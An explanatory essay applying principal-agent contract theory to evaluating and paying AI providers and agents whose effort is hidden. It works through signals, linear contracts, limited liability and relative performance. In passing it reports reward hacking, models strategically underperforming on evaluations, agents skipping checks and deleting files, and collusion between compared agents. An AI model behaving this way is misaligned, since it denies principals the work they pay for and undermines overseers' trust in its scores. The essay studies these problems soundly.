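# How informative performance signals are when AI agents are evaluated and paid for hidden effort

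## What is hidden when work is delegated to an AI agent, and what can the principal see?

Principal-agent theory is the economics of delegated work whose quality depends on something the delegating party cannot see. The principal, such as a hospital, a software firm or an individual user, hands over the task and sets the reward. The agent does the work and makes choices that use resources and improve the result. Economists call these choices effort, though Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), warns against taking the word literally. In an AI service, effort can mean running a stronger model, generating more tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce and that providers usually bill for), or checking an answer before delivering it.

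Effort benefits the principal but is a burden to the agent, so the agent gains by doing less when its effort is hidden. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on contracts traces this problem, called moral hazard, to the combination of a conflict of interests and actions that nobody can observe perfectly. Its example is insurance, where full cover may make people careless. The problem would largely go away if people were equally careful with or without cover, or if the insurer could see every careless act.

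The principal sees a signal, such as a test result, a judge's score or a benchmark figure. The evaluator is the procedure that turns the agent's work into a signal. Signals depend on both effort and luck. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes a client who pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and then measures its accuracy at 0.74. The client cannot tell whether the provider gathered plenty of training data and had bad luck with it, or gathered very little.

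A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that maps the signal to a payment. In the model from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), action *i* costs the agent c(i) and leads to outcome *j* with probability q(i, j). The contract pays t(j) for outcome *j*, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected payment net of cost, Σ q(i, j)·t(j) − c(i). Payments cannot be negative, so money flows only from principal to agent, a restriction economists call limited liability.

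Their running example has three actions. Idleness costs nothing and produces nothing. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and is equally likely to produce an outcome worth 1 or 7 to the principal. High effort costs 2 and raises the chance of the better outcome to five in six. Suppose the contract pays 1 for the outcome worth 1 and 3 for the outcome worth 7. The agent then chooses moderate effort, which earns it 2 − 1 = 1 on average, over high effort, which earns 8/3 − 2 = 2/3. If the principal removes the payment for the outcome worth 1, both levels of effort earn 1/2, and the agent chooses high effort by the usual convention that ties go in the principal's favor. The principal's expected gain rises from 2 to 3.5, even though it observes no more than before.

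Most of this theory dates from the 1970s. Holmström's lecture lists forerunners from 1969 onwards and credits James Mirrlees, in a paper written in 1975, with the first general study of how to motivate an agent to work diligently. In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell each published a criterion for when an additional signal is worth having. The application to AI services began around 2023, with Saig and colleagues' work on an outsourced classifier. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) extended the approach to language models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) treats language models themselves as the agents and examines whether models in a team will gather costly information that mainly helps a teammate.

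### Who is the agent?

The term "AI agent" is ambiguous here, because the party economists would call the agent may be a company, a model in training or deployed software. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume that AI agents maximise payment minus cost, and acknowledge that this rests "to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers". They argue that a provider may build its own trade-offs into the agent, or that the agent may absorb them in training. They may be right, but the three cases differ in who chooses, who pays and what anyone can observe.

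The relationship between a client and an AI provider is the closest match to the textbook principal-agent problem. The agent is a firm that runs language models on its own computers, and its hidden action is the choice of model. In the 2024 paper by Saig and colleagues, a healthcare organisation wants the most advanced model to summarise medical notes and agrees to a fixed price per token. Because the provider pays for the computation, it can send some of the notes, perhaps only 5%, to a smaller, cheaper model and keep the savings. The client will attribute any poor summaries to the randomness of text generation, since it sees only the text, and a score if it has an evaluator.

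The choice of model is only part of what the client cannot see. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add a second hidden choice, the number of tokens *x* that the model spends on the task. They describe expected accuracy by a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the model's ceiling and k is how fast it approaches that ceiling. An agent that receives a share α of the output's value and pays c per token adds tokens until the next one brings in no more than it costs, which happens when αMk·e^(−kx) = c. If its share is below c/(Mk), it spends no tokens at all. The curve also shows why output alone can mislead. A strong model stopped early and a weak model run for a long time can reach the same accuracy, up to the weak model's ceiling.

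The client may not be able to tell which model ran. An audit study by Cai and colleagues (2025), cited in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), concluded that detecting a substituted model from its responses alone is hard. How often providers substitute models is a separate, empirical question.

When a developer trains a model, no money changes hands between them. The model produces an answer, an evaluator scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model's "choice" is shorthand for whatever behaviour the parameters make likely, and effort is the part of that behaviour that improves the work but takes more computation, such as longer reasoning or a final check. The developer pays for the computation. The model's only cost is a penalty that the reward may include, such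 as a deduction for long answers.

A developer also sees far more than a client does. It knows which model ran, can count the tokens and can read the transcript. But it can't tell from a high score alone whether the model did the task or reached the score some other way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish reward misspecification, where designers give a system an imperfect or incomplete objective, from reward hacking, where the system exploits loopholes in the reward and subverts the designers' intent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more hopeful about the relationship between developer and model, because a designer can program or train an AI agent's "utility", which an employer cannot do to a worker. But this advantage depends on how well the designer can state the objective, so misspecification weakens it.

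**A user and a deployed agent.** Someone who asks a coding agent to repair a fault is also a principal, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) analyses ordinary conversations with AI systems in these terms. The agent determines how many files it opens, how long it reasons and whether it runs the tests. The user sees the finished work and the agent's own account of it. The paper argues that the user has to check the output because it can look competent without being accurate, and that the difficulty of checking depends on what the user knows about the subject and about AI. The difficulty also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a program can check, with open-ended research, where the user needs either considerable trust or expensive oversight.

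Who pays for an agent's effort depends on the pricing plan. A subscriber pays the same whether the agent reasons for ten seconds or ten minutes, so the provider bears the cost of the extra reasoning. Under per-token pricing, the user bears it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen therefore expect subscriptions to encourage skimping on effort and per-token pricing to encourage wordiness.

It is less clear that the deployed agent has any interest of its own in saving effort. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they also cite controlled experiments in which models strategically underperformed on evaluations. An agent can do too little simply because its provider configured it that way. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, attributed its decline on complex engineering tasks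 to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to a middle level. They interpret the episode as an AI agent becoming more frugal in a way that profits its provider. But on the facts they give, the company chose the default, so the case is at least as much evidence about providers as about agents.

Delegation can also have several layers. A firm that sells a coding agent answers to its customers and is a client of the model's supplier, and Sreenivas and Larson expect AI systems increasingly to delegate sub-tasks to one another. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents, like human ones, will have information that their principals lack, but doubts that the methods lawyers and economists have developed for human agents will work on them.

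### Hidden effort and hidden ability

A result may be poor because the provider has no better model to run, not because it withheld effort. Economists call this adverse selection, a problem of hidden information, and distinguish it from moral hazard, a problem of hidden action. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) makes the same distinction. Under adverse selection the client is unsure of the provider's type, while under moral hazard the client knows the type but cannot see what the provider does. Holmström classifies a problem as moral hazard if the parties are equally well informed when they sign the contract and only the later action is hidden.

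Hidden information and hidden action call for different remedies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists credentials, warranties and performance histories as ways to reveal hidden information, and monitoring as the way to deal with hidden action. Economists also call credentials and warranties "signals", but here the word means only what the principal observes and can reward. A benchmark result published before a sale is a kind of performance history. It is evidence of what a provider's model can do, but rather weak evidence of which model will handle a customer's requests three months later. Paying for good scores can induce a provider to run a better model that it already has, but cannot quickly make a weak model strong.

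Real cases often combine hidden choices with hidden information. In the 2024 model of Saig and colleagues, the provider's choice is hidden, and the client is also uncertain what each of the provider's AI models costs to run, though it knows which models the provider has and how their scores are distributed. A model that underperforms on purpose is an even harder case, because on the test it looks just like a model that lacks the ability.

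### Sensitivity, precision and three evaluators

A signal's sensitivity and precision matter most when it is used to judge effort. Sensitivity is how much the expected signal changes when effort changes. Precision is how little the signal varies when effort stays the same, measured as the inverse of its variance. Accounting research has long used both concepts, including in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation* (Banker and Datar, 1989).

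The outsourced classifier shows that a signal's precision is separate from its sensitivity to effort. If the client tests a finished classifier on *m* fresh cases, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true accuracy. At p = 0.74, that is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.44 with 10,000. A larger test set therefore makes the signal more precise but no more sensitive, because sensitivity depends on how much extra training data improves the classifier. A signal can even be very precise and carry no information about effort. If a good model and a cheap one both pass an easy test 99% of the time, the result hardly varies, but the principal cannot use it to infer which model the agent chose.

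Suppose a buyer wants a provider to use a good model, which costs the provider $1 more per task than a cheaper one, but the buyer cannot see which model ran. The buyer can adopt one of three evaluators, each of which returns only a pass or a fail. Both sides know the pass rates, the evaluators cost the same to use, and payments cannot be negative. The numbers are invented, but the form is realistic. Saig and colleagues build contracts on two code benchmarks that run unit tests on each program and report pass or fail, and the provider chooses among three sizes of one model family.

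| Evaluator | Passes the good model's work | Passes the cheap model's work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 5% |

Each evaluator is best on a different measure. A passes the good model's work most often, and it is also the most precise when the good model runs. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for A and 0.21 for both B and C. B is the most sensitive to the choice of model, because switching from the cheap model to the good one raises its pass rate by 40 points, compared with 20 for A and 25 for C. C is the best at rejecting the cheap model's work, passing it only one time in twenty, but it also fails the good model's work seven times in ten.

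Saig and colleagues note that expected payments rise with noise in the evaluation. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible while still making it worthwhile for the provider to run the good model, so it has to consider which evaluator to use.

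## Why does a noisy or insensitive signal make effort expensive to reward?

A buyer can reward effort through a noisy evaluation at no extra cost if the provider cares only about its average profit and accepts fines. Evaluator A, for example, passes the good model's work 80% of the time and the cheap model's 60%. The buyer could pay $2 for each pass and charge $3 for each failure. With the good model, the provider would then receive 0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $3 = $1 per task on average, exactly the extra cost of running it. With the cheap model, it would receive nothing on average. The buyer pays no more on average than it would if it could see which model ran. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, show that such payments exist for any pass-or-fail signal that responds to effort at all.

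With a worse signal, pay has to vary more with the result. If the cheap model passed 79% of the time, the buyer would have to pay $21 for a pass and charge $79 for a failure, though the average payment would still be $1. Few providers would sign that contract. An agent that dislikes risk would want compensation for swings of that size, and limited liability would rule out the charge. Noise and insensitivity therefore cost the principal money through either risk aversion or limited liability, and the formula for the cost differs between the two.

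### Compensation for risk

The usual model of risk has a linear contract, which pays a fixed fee plus a bonus for every point of the signal. The agent, here an AI provider or contractor, chooses effort e. Effort is worth e to the principal and costs the agent c·e²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The signal is

s = m·e + noise

where m is its sensitivity and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The contract pays f + b·s, with f the fixed fee and b the bonus rate.

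A risk-averse agent values uncertain pay at less than its average. Under exponential utility, a standard assumption that makes attitudes to risk independent of wealth, the discount is r/2 times the variance of the pay, where r measures risk aversion. The variance here is b²σ², so the contract is worth as much to the agent as a certain sum of

f + b·m·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²σ²/2

One more unit of effort adds b·m to expected pay and c·e to cost, so the agent chooses e = b·m/c. Noise has no effect on this choice once the contract is signed. It matters earlier, because the principal has to raise the fixed fee by r·b²σ²/2 to keep the agent willing to sign. The principal therefore ends up paying for both the effort and the risk, and chooses b to maximise e − c·e²/2 − r·b²σ²/2. Substituting e = b·m/c and setting the derivative to zero gives

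b = m/(m² + r·c·σ²)

e = (1/c)/(1 + r·c·σ²/m²)

Holmström derives the case m = 1 in his Nobel lecture. If the signal had no noise, or the agent did not mind risk, effort would be 1/c, the level the principal would choose if it could see effort directly. Noise, risk aversion and a steeply rising cost of effort all reduce effort below that level.

Sensitivity and variance affect effort only through the ratio σ²/m², which means that one can replace the other. With r = c = 1, the formulas give:

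| Sensitivity m | Variance σ² | Bonus rate b | Effort e | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Dividing the signal by its sensitivity m gives effort e plus noise of variance σ²/m², so doubling the sensitivity helps as much as cutting the noise variance σ² to a quarter. A figure for sensitivity therefore means little without the noise in the same units. For example, reporting a benchmark out of 1,000 instead of 100 multiplies its sensitivity by 10 and its variance by 100, which leaves the effort it can induce unchanged.

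Suppose the principal has already decided how much effort it wants. It must set b = c·e/m, and the cost of risk is then (r/2)·c²·e²·σ²/m². A less sensitive signal requires a higher bonus rate, which multiplies the noise in the agent's pay. In the first row of the table, effort that costs the agent 0.125 costs the principal 0.25, because the principal also pays 0.125 for the risk. Full effort of 1 would cost the principal 0.5 for the work and 0.5 for the risk, which is everything the effort is worth. A principal with a very noisy signal does better to ask for little effort. At σ² = 9, the best bonus rate and the resulting effort are both 0.1.

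A pass-or-fail signal leads to the same kind of formula. Laffont and Martimort use a convenient utility function and find that hidden effort adds a cost of

r·k²·p(1 − p)/(2(p − q)²)

where k is the agent's cost of high effort and p and q are the pass rates with and without it. The numerator contains the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and the denominator contains the squared sensitivity. For evaluator A, with k = $1 and r = 0.1 per dollar, the added cost is $0.20 per task. It would be $0.80 if the cheap model passed 70% of the time, since halving the gap quadruples the cost.

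The prediction that more risk means weaker incentives has mixed empirical support. Holmström cites a 2002 paper by Canice Prendergast, who observed that in practice riskier work often comes with stronger incentives. Prendergast's explanation is that the risk concerns productivity rather than measurement. When conditions vary and the agent can see them, the principal gains by rewarding results, because the agent then adapts. A provider that can tell hard queries from easy ones is in a similar position. The noise in the formula is luck that the agent cannot foresee or respond to, so the formula is a poor guide to how strongly to reward an agent whose main advantage is knowing where effort will improve results.

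### Why a linear contract?

This derivation depends heavily on the contract being linear. In his 1975 paper, Mirrlees considered the same normally distributed signal but allowed any contract, and found that the principal could come arbitrarily close to the result with visible effort. The principal pays a fixed wage and imposes a severe punishment if the signal falls below a very low cut-off. A signal that low is so much more likely under low effort than under high effort that a hard-working agent is almost never punished, and so needs hardly any compensation for the risk. If such contracts were workable, noise would add almost nothing to the principal's costs.

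*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gives the standard argument for linear contracts. Its agent works over many periods and can adjust its effort as results come in, so it can exploit a complicated contract. Holmström's example is a salesperson with a monthly target. If she has already met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, she may delay sales to get a head start on the next month. A linear contract removes this incentive because each additional sale earns her the same amount, regardless of her earlier sales.

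With exponential utility and a monetary cost of effort, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract over many periods is linear in the number of times each kind of event occurs. They then shorten the periods until the agent controls the average rate of change of a continuously fluctuating total. This problem has the same solution as a one-off problem in which the agent controls only the mean of a normal signal and the principal may use only linear pay. The result justifies the formulas above for an agent that can watch its running score. The justification is weaker for a provider that must commit to one model before a single blind test. That provider's position is closer to the one Mirrlees studied, although real contracts cannot threaten unlimited punishment.

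Another defence of linear pay does not assume risk aversion. Dütting and colleagues describe Gabriel Carroll's result that a linear contract gives the principal the best worst-case guarantee when the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent. A buyer is in this position if it knows one model that a provider could run but doesn't know what else is on the provider's servers.

### How should the principal weight several signals?

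A buyer may have unit tests, a judge's score and a human review of the same work. Suppose signal i has sensitivity mᵢ and variance σᵢ², the noise in each is independent of the others, and the contract pays a bonus rate bᵢ on each. To induce effort e the bonuses must satisfy Σ bᵢ·mᵢ = c·e. The cheapest way to do this is to minimise the variance of the pay, Σ bᵢ²·σᵢ², and the solution is

bᵢ proportional to mᵢ/σᵢ²

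Each signal's weight is its sensitivity multiplied by its precision, a rule Banker and Datar established in 1989. Suppose a set of tests and a human review both have sensitivity m = 1, but the tests have variance σ² = 1 and the review has variance σ² = 0.25. The review then gets four times the weight. Together they are equivalent to a single signal with m²/σ² = 1 + 4 = 5. With r = c = 1, using both raises effort to 0.83, from 0.8 with the review alone.

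The weights do not depend on how much the principal cares about what each signal describes. A customer-satisfaction score may matter a great deal to the buyer and still deserve a small weight, because it moves so much for reasons unrelated to the provider's effort. (This holds while effort is a single quantity; it changes once the agent divides effort among several tasks.)

Correlated noise alters the weights. For two signals with variance 1 and correlation ρ between their errors, the best weights are in the ratio

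(m₁ − ρ·m₂) : (m₂ − ρ·m₁)

If both signals have sensitivity 1 and ρ = 0.5, their weights stay equal, but effort is 0.57, compared with 0.67 when the errors are independent and 0.5 with one signal alone. The second signal's weight falls to zero if it is only half as sensitive as the first, and becomes negative if it does not respond to effort at all. Another provider's score on the same tasks could be a signal of this last kind. A high score suggests that the tasks were easy, so the contract marks down the first provider's result to remove the luck they shared.

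*Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004) connects this weighting to generalised least squares, a standard method for combining measurements that may have errors in common. In the model with linear contracts, exponential utility and normal noise, the generalised least squares estimate is the best stand-in for hidden effort. The paper also points out that the usual advantage of a large sample depends on independent observations, and the same caution applies to panels of AI judges. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.55, while averaging two judges with independent errors would reduce it to 0.5. Adding judges built on the same underlying model could therefore improve precision much less than their number suggests.

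### When payments cannot be negative

In the model of risk, the principal can take money from the agent. In the second row of the table above, an agent with no better alternative would accept a fixed fee of −0.24, in effect paying 0.24 in advance for the job. Limited liability rules out such payments, which makes noise costly even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

The buyer now pays a bonus B for a pass and nothing for a failure, since paying for failure would cost money and weaken the incentive. High effort earns the agent p·B − k and low effort earns q·B. The agent chooses high effort only if p·B − k is at least q·B, so the least bonus that works is

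B = k/(p − q)

and the expected payment is

p·B = k/(1 − q/p)

For evaluator A, the bonus is $1/0.2 = $5 and the expected payment is 0.8 × $5 = $4. One dollar covers the extra cost of the good model, and the remaining $3 is agency rent, the profit the provider earns because its effort is hidden. If the provider cheated by running the cheap model, it would still collect $5 on 60% of tasks, or $3 on average, so the buyer has to leave it at least $3 in profit for running the good one.

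The rent rises quickly as the signal becomes less sensitive. If the cheap model passed 70% of the time, the bonus would be $10 and the expected payment $8, of which $7 would be rent. Noise has a similar effect. If a fault in evaluator A replaced one result in five with a coin toss, the pass rates would become 74% and 58%, the bonus would rise to $6.25, and the expected payment would rise to about $4.63. When the agent is risk-neutral, the expected payment depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, and the variance of the signal no longer appears in the formula, so σ²/m² is the wrong measure for comparing evaluators.

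Rent also differs from the cost of risk in that it is a transfer from buyer to provider and wastes nothing by itself, whereas compensation for risk covers a real burden. Rent leads to waste when the buyer decides that effort is too expensive. If the good model's work is worth $3 more per task than the cheap model's, running it would create a surplus of $2. But the buyer would have to pay $4 for it, so it settles for the cheap model and the surplus is lost. Laffont and Martimort conclude that a principal in this position asks for high effort less often than it would if it could see effort.

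They also show that the rent falls when the agent can lose a limited amount. If the buyer can charge up to ℓ for a failure, the rent is q·k/(p − q) − ℓ, and it disappears once ℓ reaches q·k/(p − q). With evaluator A, a deposit of $1 per task that the provider forfeits on failure would cut the rent from $3 to $2. A deposit of $3 would eliminate the rent and restore the contract that pays $2 for a pass and charges $3 for a failure.

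Limited liability also changes how the principal should combine several results. Dütting and colleagues explain that when the agent has two possible actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning the one whose probability under high effort is greatest relative to its probability under low effort. Suppose evaluator A independently checks each task in a batch of ten. The outcome with the highest ratio is ten passes. A contract that pays only for a perfect batch needs a bonus of about $99, but the good model passes all ten tasks only 11% of the time, so the buyer pays about $10.60 per batch on average, compared with $40 if it paid $5 for each pass. The provider cannot gain by running the good model on only some of the tasks, because using the cheap model on even one task makes the good model less worthwhile on the others.

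The saving depends on the provider not learning its results during the batch. If it finds out that the first task failed, the bonus is already lost and it has no reason to run the good model on the other nine. Holmstrom and Milgrom had this kind of gaming in mind. Paying for each pass avoids it but adds almost $30 per batch in rent. Dütting and colleagues object more broadly that such finely tuned contracts depend on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities and are sensitive to small errors in them. A linear contract is safer, but in their running example it earns the principal at most 3, compared with 3.5 for the best contract of any kind. In unfavourable cases the gap can grow to a factor equal to the number of actions the agent can choose from.

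Sreenivas and Larson use a linear contract of this sort in their model of token spending. With only one model available, the agent spends no tokens unless its share of the output's value is at least c/(Mk), and the best share for the client to offer is the square root of that minimum. If the minimum is 0.04, the client offers 0.2, five times as much. The agent then stops at 80% of the model's maximum accuracy, whereas it would reach 96% if it received the full value of its work. The best share is larger when k is lower. If the agent can also choose between a cheap and a strong model, the client may have to raise the share further, to the point where the agent switches to the strong one.

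In their model, the AI model and the number of tokens fully determine accuracy, so luck plays no part. A client who knew how accuracy depends on tokens could pay only if the agent reached a chosen accuracy, and could set the payment equal to the agent's cost. The agent's rent, meaning its pay above cost, therefore comes from restricting the contract to a share of output. That restriction suits a client who does not know the relationship well enough to set a target.

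### Large providers and small contractors

A firm that serves millions of queries can mostly ignore the risk of bad luck on individual ones, but a contractor with only a few tasks will want compensation for it. Under the contract that pays $2 for a pass and charges $3 for a failure, the provider's pay on a single task has a standard deviation of $2 when it runs the good model. Over a million independent tasks, the standard deviation of total pay is $2,000, compared with costs of $1 million. Over ten tasks, it is $6.32, compared with costs of $10.

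Limited liability is therefore the better model for a large provider, and risk aversion for a small contractor. Most work on AI services uses limited liability. Sreenivas and Larson assume risk-neutral agents and rule out negative payments, as do Dütting and colleagues. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) applies these assumptions to a buyer procuring a good or service from a seller, though the seller also has private information about its costs.

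For a large provider, however, limited liability comes from the contract, not its finances. The provider could afford to forfeit $3 on a failed task, but an ordinary customer who pays a posted price cannot make it do so. A hospital network or a government department might negotiate penalties, and each dollar of penalty per failure would reduce the rent by a dollar until none was left. A small contractor may face both obstacles, since someone who cannot absorb a bad month probably cannot post a deposit either.

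The large provider's indifference to risk also depends on luck being independent across tasks. If a flawed test or a biased judge produces a correlation of 0.01 between the results of any two tasks, the standard deviation over a million tasks rises from $2,000 to about $200,000, a fifth of the provider's costs. Serving more queries does not reduce that proportion, so even a very large provider would have reason to ask for compensation for the risk of being paid based on such an evaluator.

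## When does an extra signal help, and when does it do nothing or harm?

A run of unusually hard tasks lowers all of a provider's scores together, and averaging over more tasks does not remove that kind of luck. The buyer can look for a second signal that reveals it, such as another provider's scores on the same tasks. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that a second signal allows a contract that leaves both sides better off exactly when it carries information about effort that the first signal lacks. Economists now call this the informativeness principle. Holmstrom credits Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, with an independent proof that informative signals have value.

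### Pay follows the evidence of effort

The principle comes from a condition that the best contract must satisfy. Suppose a buyer wants a risk-averse provider to choose effort e, and pays w(x) when the signal is x. The provider gets utility u(w) from its pay and bears a cost c(e). Let f(x|e) be the probability density of the signal, and f_e the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The buyer minimises expected pay subject to two constraints:

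∫ u(w(x))·f(x|e) dx − c(e) ≥ U

∫ u(w(x))·f_e(x|e) dx = c′(e)

The first makes the contract at least as good as the provider's best alternative, U. The second makes the last unit of effort bring in as much utility as it costs. Let λ and μ be the prices of these constraints, meaning how much the buyer would save if each were slightly looser. Paying a little more at one value of x costs the buyer f, helps with the first constraint by u′(w)·f, and helps with the second by u′(w)·f_e. Setting the cost equal to the benefits, weighted by their prices, and dividing by u′(w)·f gives

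1/u′(w) = λ + μ·(f_e/f)

The left side is the number of dollars needed to give the provider one more unit of utility. It rises with pay, because a risk-averse provider values each extra dollar less than the last, so a larger right side means higher pay. The term λ is the same for every result and would by itself produce a flat fee. The ratio f_e/f is the proportion by which a little more effort raises the probability of x. It is positive for results that effort makes more likely, negative for those it makes less likely, and zero on average. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive whenever effort is costly, so pay must differ from the flat fee, and it must differ more when the evidence is stronger.

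When the provider has only two actions, the ratio becomes 1 − f_L/f_H, where f_L and f_H are the probabilities of the result under low and high effort. Evaluator A's pass rate is 80% under high effort and 60% under low effort, so the ratio is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 for a pass and 1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1 for a failure. A failure is much stronger evidence about effort than a pass, and it changes pay more.

The best contract sets pay as if the buyer were estimating effort from the result. Holmström finds this surprising because the buyer in the model already knows which action the provider will choose under the contract, so there is nothing left to infer.

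The condition can require lower pay for a higher score. Suppose scores cluster around 50 on hard batches of tasks and 80 on easy ones, and effort adds five points to both. A score of 55 suggests a hard batch and high effort, while 79 suggests an easy batch and low effort, so the best contract pays more for 55. Few buyers would sign such a contract, and a provider that could lower its own scores would exploit it. The problem would disappear if the buyer could also observe how hard the batch was.

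### What a second signal has to add

With a second signal y, the derivation is the same except that the last term becomes f_e(x, y|e)/f(x, y|e). If this ratio changes with y while x stays fixed, pay should depend on y as well. If it never does, the joint probability splits into two factors:

f(x, y|e) = g(x|e)·h(y|x)

Effort appears only in the first factor, so once the buyer knows x, the distribution of y doesn't depend on the provider's effort. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for effort.

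Holmstrom proves both directions. If x is sufficient, a contract that also depends on y adds a lottery to the pay for each x. The buyer can replace that lottery with a fixed payment for each x that the provider values equally. This costs less and leaves the provider's effort unchanged. If x is not sufficient, the buyer can start from the best contract based on x alone, then raise pay slightly when y points to high effort and lower it slightly when y points the other way, keeping average pay the same. The provider's incentive improves in proportion to the adjustment, while the cost of the added risk grows with its square, so a small enough adjustment is always worthwhile.

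Noise alone never makes a signal worthless. In the linear model with r = c = 1 and a first signal with sensitivity 1 and variance 1, adding an independent second signal with sensitivity 1 and variance 100 raises effort from 0.5 to about 0.502. That gain would not cover the price of an expensive evaluator, and Holmstrom points out that his result does not measure how valuable a signal is. He also warns that the result may fail if the buyer has already restricted itself to a simple kind of contract. For example, suppose a provider's careful checking makes its scores less scattered without changing their average. The scatter is evidence of effort, but a fixed bonus per point gives the same average pay whether or not the provider checks.

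A signal can also be accurate and add nothing. An AI judge that reads only the unit test log might summarise it perfectly, but its score cannot improve a contract that already uses the test results. Similarly, the earlier second signal, which was half as sensitive as the first and had errors correlated with it at 0.5, received no weight because its expected value, given the first signal, does not depend on effort.

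A result can matter a lot to the buyer yet reveal little about the agent's effort. In Holmstrom's example of accident insurance, if care affects whether an accident happens but not how much damage it does, the best policy from a risk-neutral insurer charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes a customer's file because it skipped a check, and it had no way of knowing the file's value, the penalty shouldn't depend on that value.

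Information about what caused an outcome is valuable even when the agent does not control the cause. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort *a* determines the average time before a machine part fails. His utility from pay w is 2√w, and effort lowers his utility by a². The machine also stops if a second part fails, which he cannot influence. Suppose the average time to failure is 1/2 for both parts and he requires an expected utility of 3/4. If the owner knows only the time x until the machine stopped, the cheapest contract that induces a = 1/2 pays 4x². If the owner also knows which part failed, the cheapest contract pays x² when it was the repairman's part and (x + 1/2)² when it was the other. Average pay falls from 0.5 to 0.375. It would be 0.25 if effort were visible, so knowing the cause halves the extra pay needed because effort is hidden. A log showing whether an AI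 agent's run ended through its own error or an outage at an outside service would provide the same kind of information.

Holmstrom adds that the buyer can collect a second signal by investigating only after a bad result, or by investigating a random selection of results. Either method retains some of the signal's information at a lower cost.

### Scores of other agents on the same tasks

Other providers' scores are a signal of this kind. Suppose the first provider's score is

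x = e + d + ε₁

where d is the easiness of the tasks relative to what the buyer expected, with variance 3, and ε₁ is the provider's own luck, with variance 1. On its own this score has noise of variance 4, and the linear model with m = r = c = 1 gives effort of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. A second provider attempts the same tasks. After the buyer subtracts that provider's expected effort, its score is

y = d + ε₂

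with ε₂ also of variance 1. The covariance between the two scores is 3 and the variance of y is 4, so the best prediction of the first provider's luck from y is (3/4)·y. The luck that remains unexplained has variance

4 − 3²/4 = 1.75

and effort rises to 1/(1 + 1.75) = 0.36. The contract pays a bonus on x − 0.75y. If both providers score four points above expectation, the first gets credit for only one of them.

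Comparing a provider with more of the others filters out more of the luck they share. If the other providers' individual luck is independent and equally variable, the buyer can use the average of their scores instead of each score separately, because the average contains everything the buyer can learn from those scores about difficulty.

| Comparison providers | Unexplained variance | Effort |
|---|---|---|
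| 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.45 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.50 |

Under the controllability principle in accounting, pay should depend only on what the agent controls. Relative performance evaluation seems to break this principle, since no provider controls its rivals' scores. Holmström replies that x already contains luck outside the provider's control, and that comparing it with rivals' scores removes some of that luck. He restates the principle to say that pay should be based on the most informative measure available.

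A contest that rewards only the gap between two scores is a cruder version of the same idea. *Prizes and incentives*, by Nalebuff and Stiglitz, finds that pay based on relative performance adjusts automatically when conditions change for everyone, and that it beats individual rewards when the shared uncertainty is large. In the example, the gap x − y removes difficulty but adds the second provider's luck, leaving a variance of 2. That is much better than the 4 from the first provider's score alone and slightly worse than the 1.75 from the best weighting of the two scores. If difficulty had a variance of only 0.5, the gap would still have a variance of 2 while the first provider's own score would have 1.5, so the contest would weaken incentives. Competition between the providers helps here only to the extent that their scores give information about the tasks.

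The calculation assumes that the first provider cannot affect the comparison score. Holmström warns that comparing agents who work together discourages cooperation or invites collusion. In a team of AI agents, a contract that penalizes each agent when its teammates do well gives it a reason to withhold help. A firm that supplies both systems being compared could earn more on one by degrading the other. Holmström also notes that removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, because responding to the price is part of the job. Similarly, if a provider can tell hard tasks from easy ones, removing the effect of task difficulty from its pay would distort its decisions.

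### When the tempting alternative is a large one

The pay condition relies on a shortcut that economists call the first-order approach. The second constraint rules out small changes in effort, and the shortcut assumes that it also rules out large ones. Holmstrom acknowledges that his proof needs the provider's best action to be unique, and that he could not justify this in general. The shortcut suits AI services particularly poorly, because a provider that switches from a strong model to a cheap one makes a single large change.

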